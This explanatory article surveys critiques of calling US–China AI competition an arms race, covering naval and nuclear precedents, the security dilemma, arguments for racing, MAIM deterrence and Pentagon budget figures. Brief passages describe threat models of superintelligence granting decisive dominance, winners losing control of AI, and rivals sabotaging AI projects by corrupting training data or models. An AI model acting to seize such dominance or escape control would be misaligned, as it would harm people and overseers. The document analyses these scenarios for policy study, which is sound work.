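# Security scholars' critiques of the AI arms race framing

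## What security scholars mean by an arms race

"AI arms race" is a common name for the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to develop and use artificial intelligence. Officials, company leaders and journalists use it, often to urge their own side to win. Many scholars of international relations and security studies think the name is wrong. In their field, an arms race is a rivalry in which two or more states build up military power unusually fast in response to each other, and they doubt that competition in AI fits. They also worry that calling it a race may lead governments to skimp on safety testing and see little point in talking to their rivals.

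### The two classic cases

People have spoken of arms races since the 1850s, according to Downs, Moran and Freedman's reference entry *Arms Race*. The idea became a subject of study only after World War I, when politicians and the public, struggling to explain the war, focused on the weapons competition that preceded it.

The best-known part of that competition was the naval race between Britain and Germany, which Germany started with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. He thought that would be enough to win a defensive battle in the North Sea, and so to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. Three new ships a year for twenty years would give Germany sixty battleships by 1918. Britain would then need ninety, which the planners judged it could not afford. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*,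 a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and both navies more or less had to start again. Germany went up to four large ships a year in 1908, and in 1909 an alarmed Britain announced eight. When war came in 1914, Germany was still short of two-thirds of Britain's strength. It had 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's 20, by Moran's count, or 26 to 45 with battle cruisers and ships under construction included, according to Dirk Bönker's entry in 1914-1918-online, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

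The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted longer and went much further. In 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon, the United States had 200, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Many leading atomic scientists opposed developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them because, according to Freedman, he could not be sure that Stalin would match any American restraint. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed nine months later. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to a Pentagon figure in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. The Soviet stockpile peaked at more than 40,700 in 1986. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the world has built some 125,000 warheads, about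 97% of them in those two countries.

In both cases the arsenals grew far faster than armed forces normally do in peacetime, and each side built with the other's arsenal in mind. Each side could also compare its strength with the other's simply by counting weapons. In its naval program of 1889, Britain had already measured strength by the number of modern capital ships. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to freeze their missile numbers at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,300 for the Soviet Union. Such counts were never a perfect measure, since the missile totals left out American bombers and the superiority of American technology.

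Even the standard examples of arms races do not fit a neat pattern of action and reaction. Bönker thinks it misleading to call the Anglo-German contest the prototype of modern arms races. Until after 1906 British planners were building mainly against France and Russia, and many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the German challenge altogether. Fears could also be exaggerated. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans panicked over a "missile gap", but by 1961 the gap turned out to be in America's favor. So critics who reserve the term "arms race" for perfect action and reaction are setting a standard that even these examples do not meet.

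In Lewis Fry Richardson's mathematical model, published in 1960, the amount each side adds to its arms depends on how much the other side added in the previous period. If each side answers ten new ships with eight, the next reply is about six, the one after that about five, and the build-up dies away. If each answers ten with ten, both grow at a steady rate. If each answers ten with twelve, the build-up accelerates until one side can no longer sustain it, at which point Richardson expected war. Downs points out that the states in this model are automatons. Later researchers who re-examined the naval races, including the Anglo-German one, found instead that states acted by calculation, with a weaker challenger trying to gain ground and a stronger state determined to keep its position.

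### The security dilemma

States that want only safety can still end up arming against each other. Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups with no higher authority to protect them gather power to avoid being attacked or dominated. This makes their neighbors less secure, so the neighbors prepare for the worst. The process has no natural end because nobody in such a world ever feels entirely secure.

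Scholars of AI competition now borrow their definition of the security dilemma from Jervis (1978), who wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else, but states seldom have that option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do so could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

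Jervis gives the example of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. A line to Seistan would give Britain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum favored building but did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis notes strongly biased the analysis.

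How hard it is to reach that missing outcome depends on what the two states want. Jervis compared two simple games, which differ only in how each state ranks the possible results (1 is best):

| Result for a state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It arms, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival arms | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, both states like mutual restraint best, and each arms only if it fears what the other will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would rather arm while the other does not, so reassurance is not enough to prevent arming. Arming is the only rational move if the states play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, but cooperation becomes possible if they expect to play it indefinitely.

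Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on how much a state loses by holding back while its rival arms. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centered on this question. Opponents of a crash program believed the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Much of the argument about AI is the same disagreement over how much a state loses by coming second. Jervis added that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

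Arming is not always a mistake. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, distinguished build-ups that a state's situation requires from build-ups that suit it badly. When the situation requires a build-up, arming is the state's best policy, even if it provokes a war. A build-up that suits the situation badly leaves the state less safe, and these are the races that Glaser thinks make war unnecessarily likely. Besides the balance of power, the situation includes distance, water and nuclear weapons, which let a state deter a much richer and stronger opponent, according to an account of Glaser's work in GW Research (2012), a George Washington University magazine. The rival's motives also matter. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser writes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and clear resolve. An insecure state is a harder case,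 because the measures that would deter a greedy state may frighten an insecure one into arming.

Whether AI competition is an arms race is therefore a separate question from whether it is dangerous or unwise. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that there is no arms race, because military spending on AI falls far short of the growth required by Michael Wallace's 1979 numerical definition. He still thinks that states face a security dilemma over military AI, which could leave all of them worse off by making war faster and harder to control.

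### Three contests under one name

AI also differs from a battleship or a warhead. Scharre compares it to electricity, the usual example of a general-purpose technology, which is one that keeps improving and is used across most of the economy. AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, like nuclear fission. The gains from it also need not be zero-sum, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two states dispute a province. If AI improves Chinese hospitals, American patients lose nothing. Justin Sherman, in an essay for the think tank New America, objected that the arms race label hides this by implying that one country will gain enormously while the other faces defeat, according to HSToday's *China U.S. Competition on A.I. Don't Call It an Arms Race*.

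Sherman's other objection was that the label treats AI as a single thing. In practice people use it for at least three contests.

The phrase "AI arms race" is most literal when it refers to the contest over military uses of AI. Armed forces around the world are trying to put AI into weapons and into the planning and conduct of operations, so the word "arms" at least applies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. They also accept that it could include an arms race in military applications.

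Economic and technological leadership is a separate matter from an arms race. Scharre allows that states may well be in a "technology race" to adopt AI across their industries, and he expects the civilian benefits to matter more in the long run than the military ones. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia, and the balance of military power shifted as a result. Analysts disagree about what counts as winning a technology race. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in a July 2025 commentary (CNAS (2025)) that the United States will not win simply because American models beat Chinese ones on capability tests, since the largest benefits will go to countries that get AI into widespread use. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute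 in Washington, thinks the most reliable measures are company revenue and market share, which are measures of business competition rather than military strength.

Another race is to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly all fields. People who take this race seriously fear, or hope, that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If they are right, this race has an end point and is close to zero-sum, even if the use of AI in hospitals and factories is not. Some of them explicitly draw on nuclear strategy. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which each power's ability to attack the others' critical AI infrastructure would deter any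 of them from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

In much of the dispute, people answer a claim about one of these contests with evidence about another. For example, comparing AI to electricity is a fair reply to someone who calls the spread of AI through industry an arms race, but a weak one to someone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive, because that person does not expect AI to keep resembling electricity.

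### How AI got the label

In 2015 a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers published an open letter asking governments not to build autonomous weapons. They wrote that the key question for humanity was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting", and they meant a race to build weapons.

The label soon spread to the wider competition. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. That August, *Wired* ran a headline about a "new global arms race" among superpowers. American officials used the phrase for a different purpose than the letter had. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said while calling for more US investment that there might be an AI arms race but that "we're not yet in it". In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief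 buyer, warned in *Wired* of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Lewis observes that declarations of an arms race are usually political tools, used to press for more spending, criticize whoever is in office or appeal for measures against some danger. Within five years of the letter, people had used the phrase about AI both to appeal for such measures and to press for spending.

*Mainframes* (2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to measure how common such talk was. CSET researchers searched more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for language that describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. The number of articles using this frame grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, the year of the open letter. Most writers used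 the frame to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to push for change or criticized it. The Americans CSET most often found using it to push for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

In *Contending Frames*, a later and larger count, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. The competition frame occurred 1,702 times, more than twice as often as any of the three rival frames they tracked (killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush). It occurred 728 times in 2020 alone, appearing in 1.3% of that year's AI articles.

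Both counts include words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "competition" along with "arms race", and they cover contests between companies as well as between states. More than a fifth of the occurrences in the larger study came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The 1.3% is best read as a rough upper limit on how often American outlets called AI an arms race in 2020. More than 95% of the AI articles in that study used none of the four frames.

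## The case that AI competition is an arms race

The race framing, which describes AI competition between states as a race that one side must win, rests on an argument as well as a slogan. Pieced together from its main advocates, the argument runs:

1. AI adds to every form of national power.
2. A lead in AI may compound until it is decisive.
3. A rival, China, is trying to take the lead.
4. Nobody could verify an agreement to slow down.
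5. So the leader must go faster.

Not every advocate holds all five claims. Some accept nearly all of the argument but reject its conclusion. Advocates also change their minds. In 2020 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, helped write one of the best-known calls to win the race, and in 2025 he helped write one of the best-known warnings against trying to win it outright.

### Power of every kind

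Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members that reported to Congress and the President in March 2021. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opens the report, he and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI in cyberattacks and in cheap commercial drones, and thought only a military that used AI throughout could defend against these threats. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be ready by 2025, and asked for $40 billion for AI research as a "modest down payment".

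Schmidt and Work did not treat all of AI as zero-sum. They were happy to race alongside partners toward new vaccines, for example. But they insisted that the United States "must win" the part of the competition that sharpens its rivalry with China. They also saw that rivalry as a contest of values, because China uses AI for surveillance and repression.

The military side of the premise is clearest in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), an essay by Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. AI can observe, decide and act many times faster than a human pilot, so they think it will become irresponsible to send a human up against it. Armed forces will have to adopt AI whether they like it or not. The leader will also be the first to learn which existing weapons AI makes obsolete. British admirals grasped what submarines could do only in 1914,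 when a single German U-boat sank three armored cruisers in one morning, and by then Britain had already spent its money on battleships. (Germany, which had understood submarines first, still lost the war.)

Few critics deny that AI adds to national power, as electricity did. But this only gives a country a reason to adopt AI. The argument for getting it before other countries do depends on the idea that a lead grows over time.

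### A lead that compounds

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress.

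Aschenbrenner illustrates such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The Gulf War is good evidence of what better weapons can do once an army has them, but it is no evidence that better research would reach armies within a year or two. Aschenbrenner's argument for that speed relies on robots doing the manufacturing.

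The lead is supposed to grow because AI will take over AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does most of the research, the pace of progress depends on the quality of the best available system, so the country with that system improves fastest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. They note that even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

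If both countries' AI improves by the same process, a follower that starts three months behind stays three months behind, however fast progress becomes. But the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. At ten times today's speed, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace. To make the lead last, the leader needs a further advantage, such as more chips, or must use its lead before the follower catches up. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, expects something like this, with the winner able to forcibly stop everyone else's AI programs through threats or war.

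### China as the rival

In 2020 Allison and Schmidt called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI, in both business and national security. Chinese startups had received half of the world's venture capital for AI in 2018, and American ones 40%. China had filed two and a half times as many AI patents as the United States that year, and was producing 185,000 computer science graduates a year, compared with 65,000 in America. China also had far more data, which Allison and Schmidt considered a primary asset in applying AI. They predicted that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and that China would then quickly pass it.

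That has not happened at the frontier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a June 2026 paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson still placed China behind in advanced chips and in the performance of its best models, though not in generating electricity or building data centers quickly. The case for worrying about China has also changed. Allison and Schmidt thought brainpower mattered more than computing power, but five years later Schmidt and his new co-authors called computing power the dominant factor in AI performance.

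Aschenbrenner predicts that China will make a huge effort to reach superintelligence "if and when" its leaders wake up to AGI, but he does not claim that it was already racing there when he wrote. He thinks China could then outbuild the United States, since it added about as much generating capacity in a decade as America has in total. He also thinks it could steal whatever algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American labs. The claim that China is racing is therefore a forecast if it refers to superintelligence, though it is an observation if it refers to the broad competition in AI. Chinese spending on facial recognition or mobile payments is weak evidence for the forecast.

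### Agreements that nobody can check

Neither side would need to race if both agreed to slow down and each could verify that the other had done so. But the 2021 Commission's chapter on *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* calls arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the main reason is that the same weapon could attack under a person's remote control or under a computer's, so an inspector could not tell which by counting drones. The Commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, expecting that any commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", as The Next Web (2021) reported.

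But the Commission qualified its position with the word "currently". It urged the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways of verifying such agreements, and wanted formal talks with China. It also proposed that the United States, Russia and China each declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It conceded that nobody could verify these declarations but said they might still help, because a country that trusts others not to build risky systems has less reason to build its own. The Commission called this a prisoner's dilemma, but if reassurance is enough, it is closer to Jervis's Stag Hunt.

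Aschenbrenner is more pessimistic, and better inspections would not answer his objection. He thinks the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A total ban on nuclear weapons would be fragile, because a country that secretly built a few would have an enormous advantage. He thinks a deal on superintelligence would be fragile in the same way, because a few months of secret work could be decisive. This argument against treaties also fails if he is wrong about how much a few months are worth.

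### Why a lead is supposed to make AI safer

Aschenbrenner accepts that haste is dangerous, and argues that this is a reason to seek a bigger lead. A country two months ahead of its rival could not risk a pause, but a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment to make sure its AI was under control. He intends the race to end in arms control on the winner's terms. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

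Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a similar target in May 2026. Ferguson quotes it as wanting American policy to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", mainly by tightening controls on chip exports.

Both plans depend on China being unable to keep up. If China speeds up in response, the two countries reach the dangerous stage sooner, with no more room to slow down than before. The nuclear precedent for a deal on the winner's terms is also discouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. According to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

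### Deterrence instead of victory

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of the argument for racing, but think that trying to win outright would be a terrible mistake. They expect AI to transform economic and military power, and think that a country that alone had superintelligence could be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". They say that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", partly because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking.

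Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A US government commission on relations with China has suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily spot the site, and that China would have reason to attack it because the project might succeed or the Americans might lose control of what they built.

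The sabotage would escalate. A rival would start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear program. Next it might launch an open cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it might fire missiles at the building. Burying data centers would be a poor defense, since construction could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these threats clear in advance, build data centers away from cities and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They still want the United States to compete, by making its own chips and drones and by keeping advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states.

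Under MAIM, the fear of losing gives both sides a reason to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes deterrence seriously for this reason, but warns that the threats could escalate into war. It also points out that if AI projects became hard to sabotage with cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left.

MAIM also depends on each side knowing how close the other is to superintelligence, which is a further problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model built with far less hardware than comparable American ones. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses the case to argue that a government watching chips and data centers could miss an advance in algorithms. It could also mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a bid for dominance. A government that fears both errors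 may attack first, which is a severe form of the security dilemma.

### Ferguson's two races

Ferguson sees "two barely controlled AI races", one among about five companies and the other between the two superpowers. He compares the companies to the five mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator can police. He compares the superpowers to the United States and the Soviet Union before the Cuban Missile Crisis.

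Ferguson's main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He thinks the United States would have such a model at least six months before China, and likens this to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949. He worries that China will not wait to find out how America uses its advantage. China might take control of the waters around Taiwan, and with them the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips, perhaps just by claiming the right to collect customs duties there.

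The episode counts against the idea that a lead compounds. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. But Ferguson reports that Anthropic estimated others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

Ferguson's conclusion is the opposite of Aschenbrenner's. He wants détente, an arms control agreement on AI and joint efforts to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading. He argues that China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. This is the weakest part of his case because, as he says himself, the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up.

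### An arms race inside a wider competition

Hatz cites Geist (2016), Maas (2019) and Scharre and Lamberth (2022) for the narrower view that AI competition could include a military arms race even if the competition as a whole is not one.

Geist (2016) argues in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that states can no longer prevent a military race and should manage it instead. He wants AI researchers to monitor new weapons technology and prepare for future arms control through "Track II" diplomacy, informal talks between experts from rival countries. By contrast, a commentary in Defense One (2018) refers to a "so-called arms race" but expresses doubt that traditional arms control would work, because private companies develop AI largely in the open. So a writer's view of the label is a poor guide to their preferred policy.

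The military part of AI competition is also getting harder to separate from the rest. According to a *Financial Times* report that Ferguson quotes, the Pentagon used Claude, which Anthropic also sells to the public, alongside Palantir's targeting software in its 2026 operations against Iran.

### Where the critics disagree with the argument

Critics of the race framing reject different parts of it:

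| Critique | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Military spending on AI is too small or grows too slowly | Only the label "arms race" |
| General-purpose technologies spread, and wide use matters more than being first | That a lead compounds |
| Rivals can adapt, and new weapons take years to reach armies | That a lead becomes decisive |
| China has other aims, or races mainly because America does | That China is independently trying to take the lead |
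| States can verify some limits, or benefit from limits they cannot verify | That agreements are useless |
| The winner could lose control of its AI or provoke an attack | That the leader should go faster |

Someone can accept one of these critiques and reject the rest. For example, Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction largely agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast and how powerful AI will become. The two camps disagree about whether anyone could control it. The case for racing depends on the winner staying in control, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if a country lets AI research run itself at full speed.

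## Whether military AI spending fits the definition

Critics who argue from military spending concede the most to people who talk of a race. They can believe that AI will change warfare, that China is a dangerous rival and that the United States should adopt AI quickly, and still deny that this is an arms race. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, holds roughly this view.

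### Wallace's test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth has to come from military competition, not domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defense policies must depend heavily on each other.

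Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and policies, but he thinks they do not meet the one about spending growth. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. By this standard, a state that modernizes its forces with a particular rival in mind is not in an arms race unless its spending rises that fast. Other scholars set different thresholds, or none, but most look for a rapid rise above the normal level.

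Scharre compared this standard with Bloomberg Government's estimate that the Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2020 included $5 billion for AI-related research and development. That was about 0.7% of the total budget of over $700 billion. Scharre admitted that such estimates are crude, but thought the sum was far too small for a better estimate to change his conclusion.

This argument has a gap, because Wallace's threshold is a growth rate and 0.7% is a share of the budget. A small share can still grow very fast. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is about 31% a year and three times Wallace's threshold. But the increase averaged only about $330 million a year, or 0.05% of a $700 billion budget. So the answer depends on whether one counts only AI spending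 or all military spending.

Wallace meant all military spending, so by his definition Scharre was right. AI alone would have had to add $35 billion every year to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10%. That is seven times the total Bloomberg Government found for 2020.

Wallace's test works less well for cheap weapons. Scharre himself pointed out, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, that Ukraine sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions. Two countries could build such weapons against each other as fast as their factories allowed and barely change their total budgets.

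The test also leaves out what armed forces gain from private investment. A navy had to pay for its own dreadnoughts, but the Pentagon can buy access to a commercial AI model whose development investors funded. Scharre replies that private companies do most of the investing in AI and put little of that money into weapons, so counting it would make the word "arms" even less apt. This is a fair point about the label, but it does not show that military capability is growing slowly.

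### Why the estimates differ

Bloomberg Government's $5 billion figure for 2020 is about six times the $800 million that the Pentagon reportedly requested for 2021. The Pentagon is very unlikely to have cut its AI work by five-sixths in a year, so the two figures almost certainly count different things.

The Pentagon's budget doesn't have a line for AI the way it might for submarines. Its fiscal 2026 request was the first to give autonomy its own section, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, and asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Jason Sherman (2025) traced that money to 348 budget lines in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*. About $9.4 billion of it was for aerial drones, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. How much of this is "AI spending" is debatable, since a person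 can pilot a drone remotely. People pilot most of the drones at the front in Ukraine, according to Scharre.

The request for fiscal 2027 makes the problem plainer. Its main drone program, called Drone Dominance, would cost $53.6 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) divides the money as follows:

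| Part of Drone Dominance | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against other countries' drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics, such as leased sites and containers | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | 4.5 |
| Personnel, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |

An analyst would report $4.5 billion in AI spending by counting only the software, or twelve times as much by counting the whole program. The same document also includes a request for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", the details of which are classified.

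### The American budgets of 2026 and 2027

Scharre's figures are now badly out of date. The Pentagon's total budget rose 17%, from $861.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Even after inflation, that is well above Wallace's 10% threshold. For 2027 the administration asked for $1,450 billion, a further increase of 44%.

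The request for AI grew faster still. It included $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. Of this, $46 billion was for computing infrastructure, much of it government-owned. Another $54 billion was for autonomous and remotely operated systems, four times the 2026 request. Together, the two sums make up almost 8% of the proposed budget. These categories are broader than Bloomberg Government's, which explains some but not all of the rise from 0.7%. Funding for one office that tests autonomous systems with American commandos would have risen from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

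If Congress had approved the request, spending on AI and drones alone could have met Wallace's threshold. The "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" portion came to $102.5 billion, about 10% of the 2026 budget. That figure somewhat overstates the yearly growth, because the Pentagon planned to spend the drone and infrastructure money over several years.

But Congress has not agreed to the administration's request, which put $1.1 trillion in the regular annual spending bills and $350 billion in a separate reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. All of the $102.5 billion was in the reconciliation bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) notes that this bill was to supply nearly all the money for Drone Dominance.

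The separate bill has gone badly. In July 2026 House Republicans proposed a version with only $60 billion for defense (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*), and the Senate did not vote on one before the midterm elections. Democrats take control of Congress in January. On December 5 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said reconciliation was no longer the path for next year, though he still hoped to find the money through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

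Senators have moved some of the requested items into the regular budget, but little of the drone money. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate's spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. The administration had asked for over $74 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

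The table shows the test results with and without the reconciliation money. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation, so growth looks somewhat faster than it would by Wallace's measure.

| What one counts | From | To | Growth | Added to the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, 2026 request to full 2027 request | $13.4bn | $54.0bn | 303% | 4.0% |
| Autonomy, 2026 request to 2027 request without reconciliation | $13.4bn | $14.8bn | 10% | 0.1% |
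| All military spending, 2025 to 2026 | $861.9bn | $1,009.1bn | 17% | 17% |
| All military spending, 2026 to full 2027 request | $1,009.1bn | $1,450bn | 44% | 44% |
| All military spending, 2026 to 2027 request without reconciliation | $1,009.1bn | $1,100bn | 9% | 9% |

Without the reconciliation money, AI and drones would again be a small part of military spending. Total military spending is harder to classify. It would grow 9% in 2027, just under Wallace's threshold, but its annual growth since 2025 would still have averaged 13%.

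Little of that growth has much to do with AI. Nearly all of the increase in 2026 came from a reconciliation law passed in 2025, while the regular budget rose by only about 1%. The request for the separate 2027 bill included $47 billion for munitions, which the United States has used up quickly in its war with Iran. It also included more than $48 billion for critical minerals and $17 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. Even the $36 billion that is mostly for barracks, family housing and other facilities would count toward Wallace's total, though few people would call it part of a race with China.

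The defense budget is also less of a burden than its dollar size implies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its version the largest annual defense budget in American history, adjusted for inflation and excluding one-time funding, but it comes to 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average. Scharre describes states in an arms race as spending "ever-greater shares of national treasure", and the United States is not close to doing that.

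A new headquarters costs little compared with a fleet of ships, but it may be a better sign of how seriously an armed force takes a technology than its research budget. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. The command has until October 2027 to begin operating, according to a memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating the command requires an act of Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate some powers without one.

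### China's side of the test

Wallace required military spending to rise sharply in at least two countries at once, so a surge in American spending alone would not be enough. China's announced military budget grew 7.2% each year from 2023 to 2025, when inflation there was close to zero. This is faster than Wallace's normal range but too slow to count as an arms race. Outside analysts think China spends considerably more than it announces, but the gap affects the size of the budget more than its growth rate, which is what Wallace's test measures.

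How much military spending goes to AI is mostly guesswork. In 2021 CSET researchers estimated from a sample of purchasing contracts that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, about the same order of magnitude as American spending then. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. Transformer's account makes clear that Wang was not a neutral witness, since his company was pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget and won a $249 million defense deal in 2022. Even if he was right, three times the 2024 American request of $1.8 billion would be $5.4 billion, a small part of a Chinese military budget that is officially above $200 billion.

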